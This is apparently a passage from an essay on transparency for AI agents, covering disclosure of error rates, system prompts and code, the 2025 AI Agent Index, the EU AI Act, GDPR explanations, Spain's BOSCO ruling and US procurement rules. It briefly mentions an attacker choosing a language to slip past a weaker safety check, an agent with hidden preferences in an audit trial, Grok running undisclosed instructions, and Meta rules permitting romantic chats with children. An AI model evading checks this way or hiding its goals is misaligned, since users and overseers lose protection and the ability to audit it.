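Suppose check A allows 5% of dangerous calls when the user writes in English and 25% when the user writes in another language. Under the *phased disclosure* that Cofone and Strandburg propose, the developer would have to explain a suspicious difference like this, and reveal more of the system if the explanation wasn't good enough. The code stays private unless the published figures suggest a problem.

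They think publishing error rates raises no legitimate worry about gaming. That seems right for a lender, but an attacker could use the figures for check A to choose which language to write in. The developer could give the breakdown by language to an auditor and publish only the average. People who write to the agent in other languages would then have no way to know that the check protects them less.

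## What developers disclose today and what the law asks

Developers that keep an agent's code private can still publish test results, error rates or a description of the design, but most publish little of this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which appeared in February 2026, recorded what information was public about 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from documentation, websites, demos and papers, without testing the agents' behaviour. They asked the companies for corrections but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

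The researchers found nothing for 17% of all fields. For the fields on safety and evaluation, the figure was 56% (135 of 240).

| What the developer has made public | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Detailed records of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| The code of the harness or agent framework | 7 |
| Results of its own safety tests | 5 |
| A *system card* (a report on testing and risks) for the agent itself | 4 |
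| Testing by an outside organisation | 3 |

The seven agents with public code are Codex, Gemini CLI, Browser Use, n8n, WRITER, Alibaba's MobileAgent and ByteDance's Agent TARS. The Index leaves out tools that only write code, so it doesn't count open-source agents such as OpenCode and Aider. A survey of coding agents would probably find a larger share with public code.

Publishing code and documenting safety are largely separate practices. Claude Code is closed source, yet it was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. MobileAgent and n8n have public code, but the researchers found no documented way to stop either. A programmer could search that code for a stop control, while Claude Code's users have to trust Anthropic's documents.

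### One agent's entry

ChatGPT Agent is among the better-documented products. According to the Index, it works in a virtual computer on OpenAI's servers, with a browser and a terminal that has limited network access. It needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as paying at checkout. Its autonomy ranges from level 2 to level 4, depending on the request, on a five-level scale where the user directs everything at level 1 and only watches at level 5.

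ChatGPT Agent has its own system card, which covers topics including misuse, invented facts, fairness, hacking ability and help with dangerous weapons. It was also the only one of the 30 agents to sign its web requests cryptographically, so a website can confirm that a visitor is ChatGPT Agent.

This information is useful, but it doesn't answer the questions that source code would. A reader learns that the agent needs approval before a purchase, but not whether a permission check enforces this or requesting approval is left to the model.

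Other entries contain much less information. Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, gives users almost no opportunity to step in while it carries out tasks, and the researchers found no safety evaluation, outside testing or sandbox for it. Moonshot and Manus tied for last, each with information in one of eight safety fields.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess people's credit. The developer of such a system must give the organisations that use it instructions covering its abilities, limits, accuracy and need for human oversight. The instructions don't have to include code or prompts. A regulator can demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to check compliance and other methods have proved insufficient.

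The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The dates may have changed since then, so anyone planning to rely on these duties may want to check the current text.

Most agents that people run on their own laptops are not high-risk. Their developers mainly have to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The start date for that duty was also August 2, 2026. At the end of 2025, the Index researchers found no sign that 21 of the 30 agents disclosed this by default. The Act doesn't give the user of a folder-tidying agent a right to see its system prompt.

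### A right to an explanation

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer makes an important decision about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union established what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", but the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. A court in Vienna asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert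 also included a list of scores that the same method had produced over a year, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to a concise and understandable explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail would not be enough. One acceptable answer might be to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

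A small invented formula shows the difference:

```
score = 40 + 2 × years at current address + monthly income ÷ 100
The company accepts scores of 70 or more.

An applicant with 3 years and €2,000:   40 + 6 + 20 = 66
```

Showing the applicant the formula is algorithmic disclosure. Explaining the decision would mean telling the applicant that they fell four points short, and that two more years at the same address or another €400 a month would have been enough. Anyone can work this out from a formula with two factors, but few people could from one with 200.

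If a language-model agent made the decision, the company would have no formula to solve, but it could run the agent many times with the applicant's real income and with a higher one. If the agent approved the application in 20 of 100 runs at €2,000 and 85 of 100 at €2,400, the company could tell the applicant that more income would probably have changed the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union also held that a complex process doesn't release a company from the duty to explain, so a lender couldn't simply reply that nobody can read the model's weights.

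Because the explanation must cover the procedure "actually applied", a company that accurately described a published procedure but used another one wouldn't satisfy the court. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see. The court found Austria's general rule that trade secrets come first incompatible with the GDPR.

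The right covers only decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It could apply when an agent rejects a loan application, but it would not apply when an agent puts a tax return in the wrong folder.

### The BOSCO judgment in Spain

BOSCO is Spanish government software that checks whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. The electricity supplier enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO returns a result. When it rejects an applicant, it gives no reasons.

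Civio, a non-profit in Madrid that investigates public bodies, heard from people who thought BOSCO had wrongly rejected them. *The social value of the freedom to study source code in the Spanish Court* (2026), published by the free software campaign group FSFE, describes one of them, a widowed pensioner. She qualified even if her income was above the usual limit, but BOSCO rejected her automatically.

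In September 2018 Civio asked the government for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code. Spain's transparency council ordered the release of everything but the source code, which it considered protected intellectual property. Civio then received a set of test cases and a document describing how the program works. A lower court thought these were enough to show that BOSCO worked correctly.

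But a specification can be right when the program is wrong. Suppose the specification for a similar program says that widowed pensioners qualify at any income, and the code contains these lines:

```
1. If income is above the limit:             reject
2. If the applicant is a widowed pensioner:  approve
```

At line 1, the program rejects a widowed pensioner with a higher income, so it never reaches line 2. Someone with the code could find this fault in minutes, but anyone who had only the specification would believe the program followed the law. Test cases would expose the fault only if one of them combined a widow's pension with a high income.

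In September 2025 the Spanish Supreme Court (2025) ordered the government to give Civio BOSCO's source code. It held that an explanation of the program's functions was not enough, because Civio needed the code to check its instructions against the legal requirements. It also noted that an error in an automated system has a multiplying effect.

The government's experts had warned that releasing the code would make any security flaws more serious. The court accepted that security can sometimes justify secrecy, but found this warning insufficient because the government hadn't described the risks in enough detail and outside readers might help make the program safer.

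According to the judgment, openness about automated decisions may sometimes require access to source code, especially when a system decides on social rights. That is more cautious than FSFE's reading of it as broad support for the freedom to study public software. The ruling also concerns public bodies, so it gives nobody a right to the code of a commercial agent. In the Netherlands, a request for the code of an app that shows parliamentary debates failed in court.

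Civio won the case but reports that it was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025. The case files it has published on *Towards transparency of automated decisions* include the functional description and the test cases, but not the source code.

The order suits BOSCO because the program's rules are in its code. If the ministry replaced BOSCO with a language-model agent, the same order would give Civio a harness and prompts. Civio could check whether the prompts stated the rule about widows correctly, but would have to run the agent on many test cases to learn how often it applied the rule.

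### System prompts in US government contracts

In the United States, federal purchasing rules explicitly mention system prompts. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), allows agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

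The order directs the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to let suppliers show their ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations "or other relevant documentation". It therefore doesn't require anyone to disclose a system prompt, and a supplier could provide an evaluation instead.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from December, sets out two levels of disclosure. Agencies must always request four things:

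- the rules on acceptable use
- a card summarising the model, the system or its data
- guides for users
- a way for users to report biased answers

The memo lists system prompts only at the higher level, among the items an agency may request if it needs more information. Its examples include prompts that tell a model how to respond when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. If the supplier didn't develop the model, the agency can also ask about system prompts and other controls that the supplier added. This could cover many agents, since their makers often use another company's model. Neither list includes source code, and the memo advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights.

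Suppliers disclose information to the agency, which doesn't have to publish it. The rules exempt national security systems and expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends them. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on the memo that May.

Lawfare criticises the memo for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and choose much of what they provide. That fairly describes the basic level, which a supplier can meet with documents it already gives to customers. OMB tells agencies to amend existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them, so the complaint that these contracts get a "free pass" is overstated.

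Even the higher level could miss a bias that comes from training, as Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions probably did. An agency that read only Grok's prompt would have found nothing wrong, though it could also have requested the results of bias tests.

### The OECD's position on source code

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has non-binding AI principles that influence national policy. *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* calls for plain information about the data, factors and logic behind an AI system's output, where this is feasible and useful. It also calls for giving people harmed by the output enough information to challenge it.

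The OECD principle itself doesn't mention source code, but the explanatory text below it says that transparency doesn't "in general" mean publishing source code or other code that a company owns. The OECD's reasons are that code may be too complex to help anyone understand an outcome, and that it may be a trade secret.

The argument from complexity holds for most individuals. CK, for example, would have learned little from a credit company's code. The argument is weaker for groups such as Civio, which can find programmers to read code on everyone else's behalf, and it hardly applies to system prompts, which are written in ordinary language. The words "in general" allow exceptions to the OECD's position, so the BOSCO judgment doesn't contradict it.

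| Rule | What people can see | Who can see it | Do code or prompts count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Instructions on abilities, limits and oversight | Organisations using the system | Regulators can get code as a last resort |
| AI Act, systems that talk to people | That they are dealing with an AI | The people using it | No |
| GDPR | An explanation of how the system used their data | The person the decision affects | An algorithm alone is not enough |
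| BOSCO judgment | Source code | Civio, which requested it | Yes, for this program |
| OMB memo | Four kinds of document, and more on request | The agency buying the model | Prompts are optional |
| OECD principle | Plain information about factors and logic | People the output affects | Generally not code |

### Publish the prompt or explain the decision?

Supporters of mandatory disclosure worry about influence that users can't see. *AI Transparency*, from the conservative think tank America First Policy Institute, lists system prompts among the places where political bias can enter a chatbot. It proposes that Congress require the largest developers to publish how their systems should behave, but leave the choice of values to the developers. Customers could then switch to a product they preferred, and people suing a company could show that its safeguards were worse than its competitors'.

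Its most persuasive example is a set of internal Meta rules that Reuters obtained in August 2025. The rules allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. Meta removed those passages after journalists asked about them. A company that had to publish its rules would have a strong reason not to write such passages.

The America First Policy Institute proposes a "system specification" and doesn't ask for the prompts themselves. The specification would describe the developer's intended values, its policies on different kinds of content, known limitations and changes made during training. It can cover behaviour that comes from training, which a prompt leaves out. But a company writes it for the public, so it can differ from the instructions the model receives. In July 2025, xAI could have had a specification promising balanced answers on its website throughout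 the 16 hours when Grok was running the extra instructions.

Publishing the prompt itself would take a developer little work, because the file already exists, and would let outsiders run ablations on the exact wording. A duty to publish prompts would at least have given the analysts in Anthropic's trial a chance to find out about the agent's hidden preferences.

The case for explaining individual decisions is that a person who has been refused a loan or lost a job wants to know why, and whether anything can change the result. A 10,000-word prompt would rarely tell them. For this reason, the Court of Justice of the European Union and the OECD both favour explanations.

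However, the company that made the decision usually writes the explanation, and CK's case shows how misleading such explanations can be. Explanations also make patterns hard to see. Suppose that a fault like the one in the example program wrongly rejects 20,000 people, and that 1% of them ask why. The company would correctly tell each of these 200 people that their income was above the limit. None of them would have much reason to suspect the program, but one person reading the code could find the fault that affected all 20,000.

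When an agent decides on benefits, loans or jobs, each person therefore needs a reason they can understand, and someone outside the organisation needs access to the code and prompts. Most agents don't make such decisions, so a right to an explanation would rarely apply to them, and requiring developers to publish the prompt is more useful.

If such a law covered only "the system prompt", a developer could move its instructions into tool descriptions, skills or reminders and still comply. The law would have to require developers to publish all the standing text they supply to the model, with personal data removed and every change dated. A regulator could enforce it by recording what the model receives and comparing that with the published version.
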